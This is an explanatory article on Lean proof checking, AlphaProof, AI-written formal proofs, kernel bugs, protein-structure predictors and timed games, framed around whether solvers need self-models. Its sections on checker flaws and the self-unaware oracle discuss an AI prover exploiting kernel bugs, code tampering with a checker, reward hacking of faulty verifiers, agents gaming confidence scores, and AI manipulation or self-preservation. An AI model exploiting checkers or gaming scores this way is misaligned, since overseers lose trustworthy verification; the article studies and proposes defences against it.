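A DRAT proof settles one formula with finitely many variables. Proof assistants extend the same kind of checking to the rest of mathematics, including statements about all whole numbers or all complex numbers. People or programs write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and the proof assistant checks every step down to the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

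### A goal and three tactics

Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, it looks like this:

`∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". "Prop" indicates that P and Q stand for statements. To prove it, a user applies tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. Three tactics are enough here, one of them used twice:

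| Tactic just applied | Hypotheses | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro P Q h` | P and Q are statements; h : P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | the same | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.right` | the same | P |
| `exact h.left` | the same | none |

The first tactic assumes that P ∧ Q holds and names this assumption h. The second splits the goal into its two halves. The third, `exact`, supplies a complete proof of a goal, here one half of h.

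Lean displays the hypotheses and goals as the tactic state. The full problem state also contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorems that a proof may cite, such as the nearly 300,000 in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The full state does not include failed attempts or time spent. A prover that tries forty tactics that fail before `constructor` reaches the same state as one that tries `constructor` first.

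### What the kernel checks

As the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, which contains the complete argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give this term for the example:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A proof that P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P is a function that turns any proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q ∧ P. It takes a pair (hp, hq), where hp is a proof of P and hq is a proof of Q, and returns (hq, hp).

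The proof kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Since ⟨hq, hp⟩ pairs a proof of Q with a proof of P, its type is Q ∧ P, as required. If the function returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, the type would be P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject the term.

The verdict is therefore a function of three things:

K(E, S, t) = accept or reject

E stands for the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, S for the statement, and t for the term. Like the transition probability in chess, the formula has no variable for the solver. After `intro`, Lean's simplifier can finish the example with the single tactic `simp [h]`. This may produce a different term, but the kernel accepts it too. The tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any bad term they build.

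A kernel checks a formal proof by the same rules, regardless of the proof's length or how long it took to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days, with 13 million lines.

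The kernel can't tell whether S is the statement that somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a, b and c can all be 0, which makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it has no valid proof. A proof can also be correct but prove a different theorem from the one intended. About 290 of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

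Checking the statement takes a person who understands the mathematics, but that person doesn't need to know anything about the prover either.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. Its network receives the tactic state as text, and an action is a tactic, also written as text. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, and an attempt ends when Lean verifies a proof or time runs out.

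When a tactic splits a goal, the score counts only the longest branch. In the example, each half needs one more tactic after `constructor`, so each scores −1. The state before `constructor` scores −2 and the starting state −3, although the proof uses four tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty. The proof with `simp [h]` scores −2, so AlphaProof's search would favor it, but the kernel accepts both proofs.

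The network has 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates the score from each state, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try in Lean. One successful tactic is enough to solve a goal, but if that tactic splits the goal, the search has to solve every part.

Training began with about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematical text. The network then learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. In the main stage, it learned from its own attempts. Self-play in Go can reach every position from the empty board, but mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements. A language model translated about 1 million problems into roughly 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the translation stated.

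For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the target, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying again. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one of Google's AI chips, or TPUs:

| Computation per problem | High-school competitions | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (undergraduate) |
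|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with variants | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days, with variants | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The Olympiad column leaves out geometry. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

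Training on variants changes the solver's weights while it works on the problem, but the problem stays the same. The kernel would accept the same terms as proofs on the third day as on the first.

AlphaProof's network, like AlphaZero's, learns its estimates from its own attempts, so they partly predict the solver's own later behaviour. They can speed up the search, but they don't affect which proofs are correct.

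Mistakes also matter less for a prover than for a chess player, who can't take a move back. AlphaProof can return to any state it has already visited, so a useless tactic wastes only time. A record of its own weaknesses would help it allocate limited computation, but a prover with unlimited time could list every possible term and run the kernel on each, and would eventually find a proof if one exists.

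### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. In ordinary notation, for every complex number s:

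if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean's definition has to assign one.

The proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers began checking it at once, and the community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence in the proof. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including some that outside programmers had written in different programming languages. The certification mentions neither Claude nor Anthropic.

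*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, with instructions for repeating the checks. One kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche didn't support one construction in the proof, so it returned no verdict rather than a rejection, much as a SAT solver can return "unknown" rather than "unsatisfiable".

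Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda verified all 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend, and that these theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also began a guide to the argument for human readers. By 22 November it was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before they had a complete, readable account of why.

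On 25 November, Luke Sernau posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same statements. Rubinstein also checked this version, and all six kernels in the test accepted it within five hours. Both times, Rubinstein needed only the files and the checking software. The checks would have run the same way on a proof from a rival company or an anonymous email.

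### When the checking software is wrong

Whether a term proves a statement is a question of logic, but a program does the checking, and programs have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

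The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it relied on two unrelated mistakes, one in each program. Another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix for Lean ready an hour after that report. The current version of nanoda already had a fix for its mistake.

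Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the case as evidence against relying on independent checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no independent checker that has caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and adds that Isabelle has had such errors too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers only part of the criticism, because these mistakes were found through a deliberate search for bugs, not through a proof that someone had presented as genuine.

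Flaws can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. He developed the checker con-leche in response to the bugs found that summer. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if a certain version of set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

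*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision. One of the programs that checked the Riemann proof therefore came from the same family of language models as the proof. But Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's proof, and the certification also relied on kernels that other people had written. De Moura warns that the compiler and other software con-leche runs on may still contain bugs. Lean now also includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

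These flaws don't mean that a prover needs a self-model. Even a faulty checker's verdict doesn't depend on the prover's identity, so the false Collatz disproof would have passed whoever submitted it. To exploit such a flaw deliberately, a prover needs information about the checker, which is part of the prover's environment.

A prover could also influence the result through its source code, because compiling a Lean project can run code that the prover wrote. Xena's author put the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before first trying to compile them, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. In principle, such code could also tamper with the checker. For the Riemann hypothesis, the final checks therefore used an export that contains the proof as data, with no code to run. This limits the prover to submitting a term, much as an ordinary chess interface limits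 a player to legal moves.

### Not required, but possibly present

The kernel checks only the proof, so its result doesn't reveal whether the prover has a self-model. Formal proof doesn't require one, but the strongest provers of 2026 have at least some of the ingredients. Claude, for example, is a general language model trained on text that includes descriptions of language models and of Claude itself, and it can answer questions about what it is. Claude may not use this information when it writes a proof, or it may use it to organize a long project, but the finished proof doesn't show which.

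In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a capable system with no self-model. It would build a model of the world by learning to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. But that model would have no special entry for the system itself, its parts or its effects. To find a cure for cancer, people would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it describes. Byrnes argued that such a system would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it wouldn't know that it existed as a thing in the world.

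As a simple example of self-unawareness, Byrnes first offered any program that takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and prints an output. He reasoned that a correctly computed function has the same answer wherever the computation happens. He withdrew the example after a commenter replied that an agent with a concept of its own actions could also be deterministic. His reasoning showed only that the answer doesn't depend on the machine, and a program can still use a description of itself to reach that answer.

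The oracle could also come to model itself without identifying the model as itself. Suppose newspapers report that an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, and that same oracle reads the reports. It will model the oracle in Mexico like anything else in the news. If somebody then asks about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that scientists in Mexico will get the answer from their oracle. Its output now depends on a representation of its own computation, so it has a self-model in the sense used here. Byrnes suggested avoiding the problem by asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

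The same commenter's more serious objection was that people often predict the world better when they know they affect it. If the training data describe a world that contains the system and its effects, training for better predictions may produce the self-model that Byrnes wanted to leave out. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware.

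Byrnes conceded that his definitions and examples needed work and called the post brainstorming. In reply to another commenter, he explained how he hoped to keep a system from steering the world through its outputs. To do such steering, he said, a system must know both about events in its own computation, such as having written a 0 to a register, and about what those events cause outside. One could try to remove the second kind of knowledge by cleaning the training data. The other commenter doubted that this would work, having once helped to anonymize advertising data and found that the remaining information still narrowed a customer down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to block the first kind by designing the hardware and software so that facts about the running computation never enter the world model.

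This would block direct access, but a system could still learn about itself by reading. Today's language models can learn a great deal about themselves from text without access to the registers they run on. Byrnes maintained that no amount of third-person information can add up to a first-person point of view. Studying current models can't settle this question, because their developers supply the connection between the two by training them to answer as a named assistant.

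### Training on formal mathematics alone

A prover trained only on formal statements and proofs would avoid most of this difficulty. Its data would not mention newspapers, companies or supercomputers, so it would have little evidence that it was a program running on a particular machine. Byrnes makes a similar point about chess programs, which can plan ahead by considering consequences inside the algorithm but have no way to reason about how their computation affects the physical world.

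Such a prover could still learn patterns in its own behavior, as AlphaProof does when it estimates how long a proof will take. It could also learn about programs like itself, because formal libraries can describe software. The consistency proof for con-leche is a long Lean proof about a proof checker. A prover trained on it would learn facts about a program that might later check its proofs, with nothing to indicate the connection. Similarly, the SAT solver in the previous section received a formula that contained its own code.

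Formal data would not stop a prover from exploiting a faulty checker. If training rewards every term that the kernel accepts, a prover that stumbles on a bug will get the reward and exploit the bug again, even if it doesn't know what a kernel is. Byrnes considers this kind of trial and error much easier to control than planning with foresight about the real world. A commenter disagreed and imagined a program whose only aim is to fill memory with zeros, but which finds one security hole after another by luck and does enormous damage. Developers can at least reduce the risk for a prover by rewarding only terms that several independent kernels accept.

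The main drawback of training only on formal mathematics would probably be a less capable system. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's initial training on ordinary code and mathematical text as an essential foundation, because far fewer formal examples were available. So even AlphaProof was not trained on formal mathematics alone, and its initial training text may well have included discussions of computers and theorem provers.

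Formal material is much less scarce now. De Moura puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million. But general language models wrote much of the new material, and it contains English names and comments. Developers could delete the comments and replace the names with numbers without invalidating any proof. But that would remove clues about what the definitions mean, which may be part of what makes ordinary text so useful for training a prover.

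## Protein folding: fixed physical laws without written rules

Physics determines how a protein folds, but nobody can give a solver the laws of physics as a complete set of rules simple enough to compute the answer from. For that reason, protein folding isn't a formal domain like the other four. The right answer comes from experiment, and a predicted structure has no certificate, so checking it also takes laboratory work.

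A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common types. Biologists call each link a residue and write the chain as a string of letters called its sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, or structure. The task is to work out the structure from the sequence.

### What a predictor takes in and puts out

One approach is to simulate the forces between the atoms, but this takes far too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to use evolutionary statistics instead. Two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. A predictor can look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which lines up related sequences, often from other species.

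*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Its inputs are the sequence, an MSA and, where available, a few known structures of related proteins. It outputs coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, along with estimates of its own error. It learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. At the time, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. The network learns regularities from these examples, such as how to place hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a formula for them. Its accuracy drops substantially when the MSA has fewer than about 30 sequences.

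The counterpart of the transition probability in chess is

P(x | q, e)

where x is the protein's shape, q is its sequence, and e is everything else that affects folding, such as temperature, acidity and other molecules nearby. The formula has no term for the predictor. But the predictor usually receives only q and a small part of e, so the question it has to answer is sometimes badly posed.

Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they keep moving and have no fixed shape, so no single structure can describe them. Other proteins have several stable shapes. Cereblon, a protein that some drugs target, is open on its own and closed when a drug molecule binds to it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Running it many times with different random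 numbers doesn't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

A protein's shape can also depend on which molecules it binds and how many copies of it join together. A predictor can sometimes get the shape right without this information. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted proteins that fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule, even though its input didn't include the haem. Jumper and colleagues explain that it is trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". That structure may differ from the protein's most common shape in a living cell. For example, if experimenters mostly study a protein with a drug attached, the PDB will mostly contain the shape with the drug.

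Resolving these ambiguities requires either more information about the protein and its surroundings or allowing several answers, and information about the predictor wouldn't help.

### Blind tests since 2020

Every two years, research teams compete in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organizers release sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, the teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. Two years later, most of the best teams were using AlphaFold 2 in some form, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023).

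AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, during that year's competition, and many teams adopted it at once. It extended prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. When its developers tested it on ten RNA targets from the 2022 competition, it did better than the best entry made by AI alone but worse than the best team with human experts. In the 2024 competition, at least some predictions captured the overall fold of each single-protein target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Predictions of complexes improved only moderately. One group succeeded on over 60 percent of targets in which an antibody binds to another protein, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* notes that it did so without relying mainly on AlphaFold.

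CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a plateau. The organizers therefore concentrated the 2026 round on weak areas, such as immune complexes, large assemblies, and RNA with no known relatives. They also released targets first without the number of copies of each chain, then with it.

The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in the Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. The article gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

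Outside CASP, Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its drug-design system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with proteins and small molecules.

### How a predictor estimates its own error

One kind of output concerns the solver: its confidence scores. The best known is pLDDT, which predicts a measure of accuracy called the local distance difference test (LDDT). For an atom a, *CONFIDE* (2025) writes the measure as

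LDDT(a) = (1/|R|) Σ_{m∈R} (1/4) Σ_{c∈{0.5, 1, 2, 4}} [ |d_pred(a, m) − d_true(a, m)| < c ]

R is a set of other atoms, normally those near a, and d is the distance from a to each of them, in ångströms. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predicted distances from an atom to its four neighbours are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5. One distance passes the strictest test, two pass the next, and three pass each of the others. The score is the average of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 3/4, or about 0.56. Programs usually multiply it by 100.

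A predictor can't calculate the LDDT of its prediction for a new protein, because the true distances are unknown. During training, AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a protein from the PDB, for which the true distances are known. The training program computes the prediction's actual LDDT, and a small network learns to estimate that score from AlphaFold 2's final internal values.

The confidence scores were harder to train in AlphaFold 3. The model builds a structure by starting with random atom positions and removing the noise step by step, but its main training covers only one step at a time, so it produces no finished structure whose errors can be measured. Abramson and colleagues therefore had the model generate complete structures during training, in fewer steps than usual, and trained the confidence scores on the errors in those structures.

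For each pair of residues i and j, predicted aligned error (PAE) is the predictor's estimate of how far off residue j would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at residue i. If a protein has two rigid parts and the predictor gets both shapes right but joins them at the wrong angle, the pLDDT can be high throughout, but the PAE between the parts should reveal the problem.

How accurate are these estimates? On 10,795 protein chains newer than its training data, AlphaFold 2's scores fitted the line

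LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. Individual chains varied much more. The correlation was 0.76, which means that pLDDT accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in accuracy. CASP's organizers call the estimates that predictors attach to their own structures consistently reliable.

AlphaFold's confidence scores are less reliable for answering other questions. Users often want to know the chance that a predicted interface between two proteins is good enough for their purposes. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, point out that the scores rank predictions well but were never meant as probabilities. They convert the scores into probabilities by comparing them with observed success rates, without changing the ranking. A conversion worked out on one kind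 of complex works less well on another, but a small number of solved structures of the new kind is enough to correct it.

pLDDT scores can be no help in judging predictions about mutations. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares the structural changes that AlphaFold 3 predicts for mutated proteins with the real changes. The predictions were no better where pLDDT was high, and restricting the comparison to structures with a score of at least 90 didn't help. This isn't surprising, since pLDDT estimates how accurate a structure is overall, and a very accurate structure can still miss a small shift caused by a mutation.

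### Is a confidence score a self-model?

A self-model has to affect the solver's outputs, so a score that a program only prints for its users doesn't qualify. But AlphaFold 2 used its confidence scores to choose its output, running five trained networks on each target and keeping the prediction with the highest score. AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 structures and ranks them mainly by confidence, with penalties for faults such as overlapping atoms.

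*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) measures how much this selection helps on 18 complexes from the 2024 CASP. Its measure of accuracy is DockQ, which scores the interfaces between proteins from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 usually counts as a success.

| Predictor | Average of 25 attempts | Most confident attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.478 | 0.511 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.405 | 0.450 |

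The gains are modest, and 18 complexes is a small sample. On another measure of the same complexes, the prediction with AlphaFold 3's highest confidence score was slightly worse than its average prediction, at 0.638 against 0.642. Selection matters more for antibodies, where AlphaFold 3's top-ranked structure kept improving as the number of random starting points rose from 5 to 1,000.

So the scores do affect outputs, but it is less clear that they represent the solver. pLDDT estimates a quantity that depends only on the structure and the protein, so the same coordinates would have the same true LDDT if another program had produced them. A low score can also reflect a property of the protein alone. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), for example, treats residues that score below 70 as predicted to be disordered.

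On the other hand, the predictor computes the scores from its own internal values, and it learned to do this from its own mistakes. Two predictors can give the same residue different scores because one has learned less about that protein family. A confidence score is therefore a limited self-model, like KataGo's predictions of its own error. It estimates how wrong the output is likely to be, but it doesn't represent the predictor as a program that exists somewhere and affects other things.

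A folding network can predict structures without estimating how accurate they are. *SimpleFold* (2025) trained its folding network first, froze it, and only then trained a separate module to produce pLDDT, a confidence score. The network would generate exactly the same structures without that module.

Another program can also do the selecting. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a task in the 2024 CASP that asked teams to pick the best five structures from thousands generated by a system called MassiveFold. A fallible predictor that makes several attempts can therefore benefit from estimating its own accuracy, but it doesn't have to. The estimate would serve no purpose if all the attempts were correct.

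General language models can describe themselves in words, but they may lack even this thin self-model for proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures. According to an AI-written summary of the results, the agents did reasonably well when they could search databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

Relying heavily on confidence scores is also risky. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an AI agent that reorganizes AlphaFold 3's input to improve its predictions of protein complexes. In one setting, the agent sees AlphaFold 3's structures and confidence scores but not their true accuracy. Its instructions include a warning that higher confidence doesn't guarantee a correct interface. An agent that only maximized the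 score might find inputs that lead AlphaFold 3 to assign high confidence to wrong structures, much as the adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged.

### How predictions get back into the data

A protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts, so computing a prediction doesn't change the problem. To see how AlphaFold 2 works, Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from its computation. For LmrP, a bacterial protein, the model found the final structure almost immediately. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the structure until nearly the end. The extra computation had no effect on ORF8 itself.

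But predictions do affect the data from which later predictors learn, sometimes by design. In a process called self-distillation, Jumper and colleagues used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, kept the parts predicted with high confidence, and trained a new network from scratch. 75 percent of the new network's training examples came from these predictions and 25 percent from the PDB.

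Self-distillation could reinforce mistakes, since any error the first network made with high confidence would pass the filter. Jumper and colleagues made simple copying difficult by giving the new network less information, such as cropped proteins and smaller MSAs. The final network was considerably more accurate than one trained only on experimental structures, so any harm from repeated errors was smaller than the benefit, at least on average.

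AlphaFold 3 learned partly from structures predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2. Its step-by-step method tends to produce plausible but false structure in disordered regions, which the older program usually showed as long, loose ribbons. Abramson and colleagues added the older program's predictions to the training data. AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar ribbons, which greatly reduced the false structure. The ribbons are an artifact of the older program that people had learned to read as a sign of disorder, and they don't accurately show a moving chain.

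Public databases spread predictions much more widely. DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reports on an open atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2. Anyone can train a new predictor on such collections. As long as the structures are labeled as predictions, developers can decide how far to trust them.

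### Experiments that start from a prediction

Predictions can also affect the experimental structures, where their influence is harder to spot. When X-rays pass through a protein crystal, detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not their phases, meaning how their peaks line up. Crystallographers need both to calculate a map of the electrons. In a method called molecular replacement, they borrow the first phases from a model that resembles the protein, calculate a map, adjust the atoms to fit it, and repeat. Because part of the map comes from the model, the map can seem to confirm the model even where the model is wrong, a problem known as model bias.

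The problem is older than AlphaFold. About 80 percent of crystal structures relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold existed, according to figures in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* notes that prior expectations have always shaped experimental structures to some degree, for example through standard values for bond lengths and angles. But the starting model, which used to be an experimental structure of a related protein, is now often a prediction for the protein itself.

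Predictions work very well for this purpose. *AlphaFold two years on* reviews a test on 215 structures that crystallographers originally solved by measuring the phases in extra experiments, probably because molecular replacement had failed. AlphaFold's predictions were good enough to solve 208 of them, and automatic refinement then produced a high-quality model in 87 percent of cases. *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports a similar test on a large set of structures, in which AlphaFold 2 and other methods left only 3 percent unsolved.

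These figures suggest that predictions are usually close enough to the truth to make serious bias unlikely. They don't measure the bias itself, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of its size across the PDB. Researchers could estimate it by taking structures with measured phases, solving them again from predictions, and checking whether the remaining errors are in the direction of the prediction.

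The best-documented mistake comes from other kinds of experiment. Researchers had used AlphaFold 2 to predict how two human proteins, MAGEA4 and RAD18, fit together. Mutations and magnetic resonance measurements, which show which residues respond to binding, seemed to support the prediction. *Crystal structure of MAGEA4 MHD-RAD18 R6BD reveals a flipped binding mode* then showed that part of RAD18 binds the other way round. The predicted surface on MAGEA4 was roughly right, but the wrong residues were matched up, and the earlier experiments missed this because they could identify the surface but not the direction of binding. This single case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

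Crystallographers have several safeguards. They normally keep a small share of the measurements out of the fitting and check the finished structure against them. *Modes and model building in SHELXE* explains that SHELXE, a program for interpreting the maps, has an option to ignore the area the starting model occupied, so it has to trace the protein from what the data show elsewhere. A related program, ARCIMBOLDO_SHREDDER, cuts a prediction into fragments and combines the traces from each one, so that nothing in the result comes directly from the original model. *Verification* describes how this program checks a solution region by region.

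### Correcting for the bias without a self-model

Suppose model bias leaves an experimental structure a tenth of the way from the truth towards the prediction it started from. If the prediction was off by 2 ångströms, it would appear to be off by only 1.8. A predictor trained on this structure would learn part of the old error. Its confidence score, which is its existing self-model, depends on the same reference structures, so it would be trained to underestimate the error instead of correcting the bias.

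A richer self-model wouldn't add much. The developers need to know which training structures started from a prediction, but it matters little which program made the prediction. Many predictors build on AlphaFold 2 and probably share many of its errors, so a structure biased towards one program's mistake is a poor training example for all of them.

Training cutoff dates offer some protection. AlphaFold 2 was trained on PDB structures released by the end of April 2018, before it existed. AlphaFold 3's cutoff was the end of September 2021, less than three months after AlphaFold 2's publication. Predictors trained on more recent structures lack this protection, but their developers can give less weight to structures that started from a prediction, or test the predictor on structures with measured phases. Users can recalibrate the confidence scores as Sagadinov and colleagues describe, using structures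 solved without a prediction.

A prediction cannot change a protein's shape, but a widely used predictor slightly influences what the PDB will eventually contain. If predictions were judged against the PDB's future contents instead of the protein's actual shape, a predictor could score better by modelling that influence, but only by agreeing with errors it had helped to cause.

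## Games in which thinking uses up time

Most tournament chess games have a clock, and a player who runs out of time usually loses. The clock doesn't affect the pieces or the legal moves, but it changes the task because time spent on one move is no longer available for the next.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classify environments by what can happen while an agent deliberates. An environment is static if it can't change during that time and dynamic if it can. It is semidynamic if only the agent's performance score changes as time passes. They classify chess as static without a clock and semidynamic with one. Taxi driving is dynamic because the other cars keep moving while the driver thinks.

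In timed chess, the time left helps decide who wins, so it belongs to the problem state as defined here. The state of a timed game therefore changes while the solver computes, even if only the clock changes, and this is a simple case of feedback from computation. People who call timed chess semidynamic instead treat the clock as separate from the environment.

### A small network that sets the search time

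*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied this feedback in Speed Hex and Speed Go. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Each player starts with a supply of clock ticks, and every simulation (one pass through the tree of possible continuations) uses one.

The solver has two parts. The planner is a network and search in the style of AlphaZero, which the researchers trained by self-play and then froze. The gate is a much smaller network that sets, before each move, how many simulations the planner will run. The options are 2, 8, 32 or 128 in Hex, and 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go. The gate's inputs are the board, the planner's internal features for that board, the planner's estimate of the likely result, and the time left. The gate learned from the results of games in which it set the search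 times for both sides, without being given the value of a tick.

Without a clock, the solver would not need a gate. In a Hex tournament between search budgets, the planner's average score rose from 0.34 with 2 simulations per move to 0.71 with 128, so without a clock it should always use 128. But at 128 simulations per move, a supply of 300 ticks would last only two moves, and a player may have to place about 60 stones.

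In the main experiments, a planner that ran out of time kept playing, but its network chose the remaining moves without search. Muppidi and colleagues preferred this rule to an immediate loss, which made the task too easy. When they tested immediate loss in Hex, the gate scored 0.89 on average against a constant 128 simulations, and 0.69 against a constant 32, the toughest fixed budget. It could win largely by conserving time while its opponents ran out.

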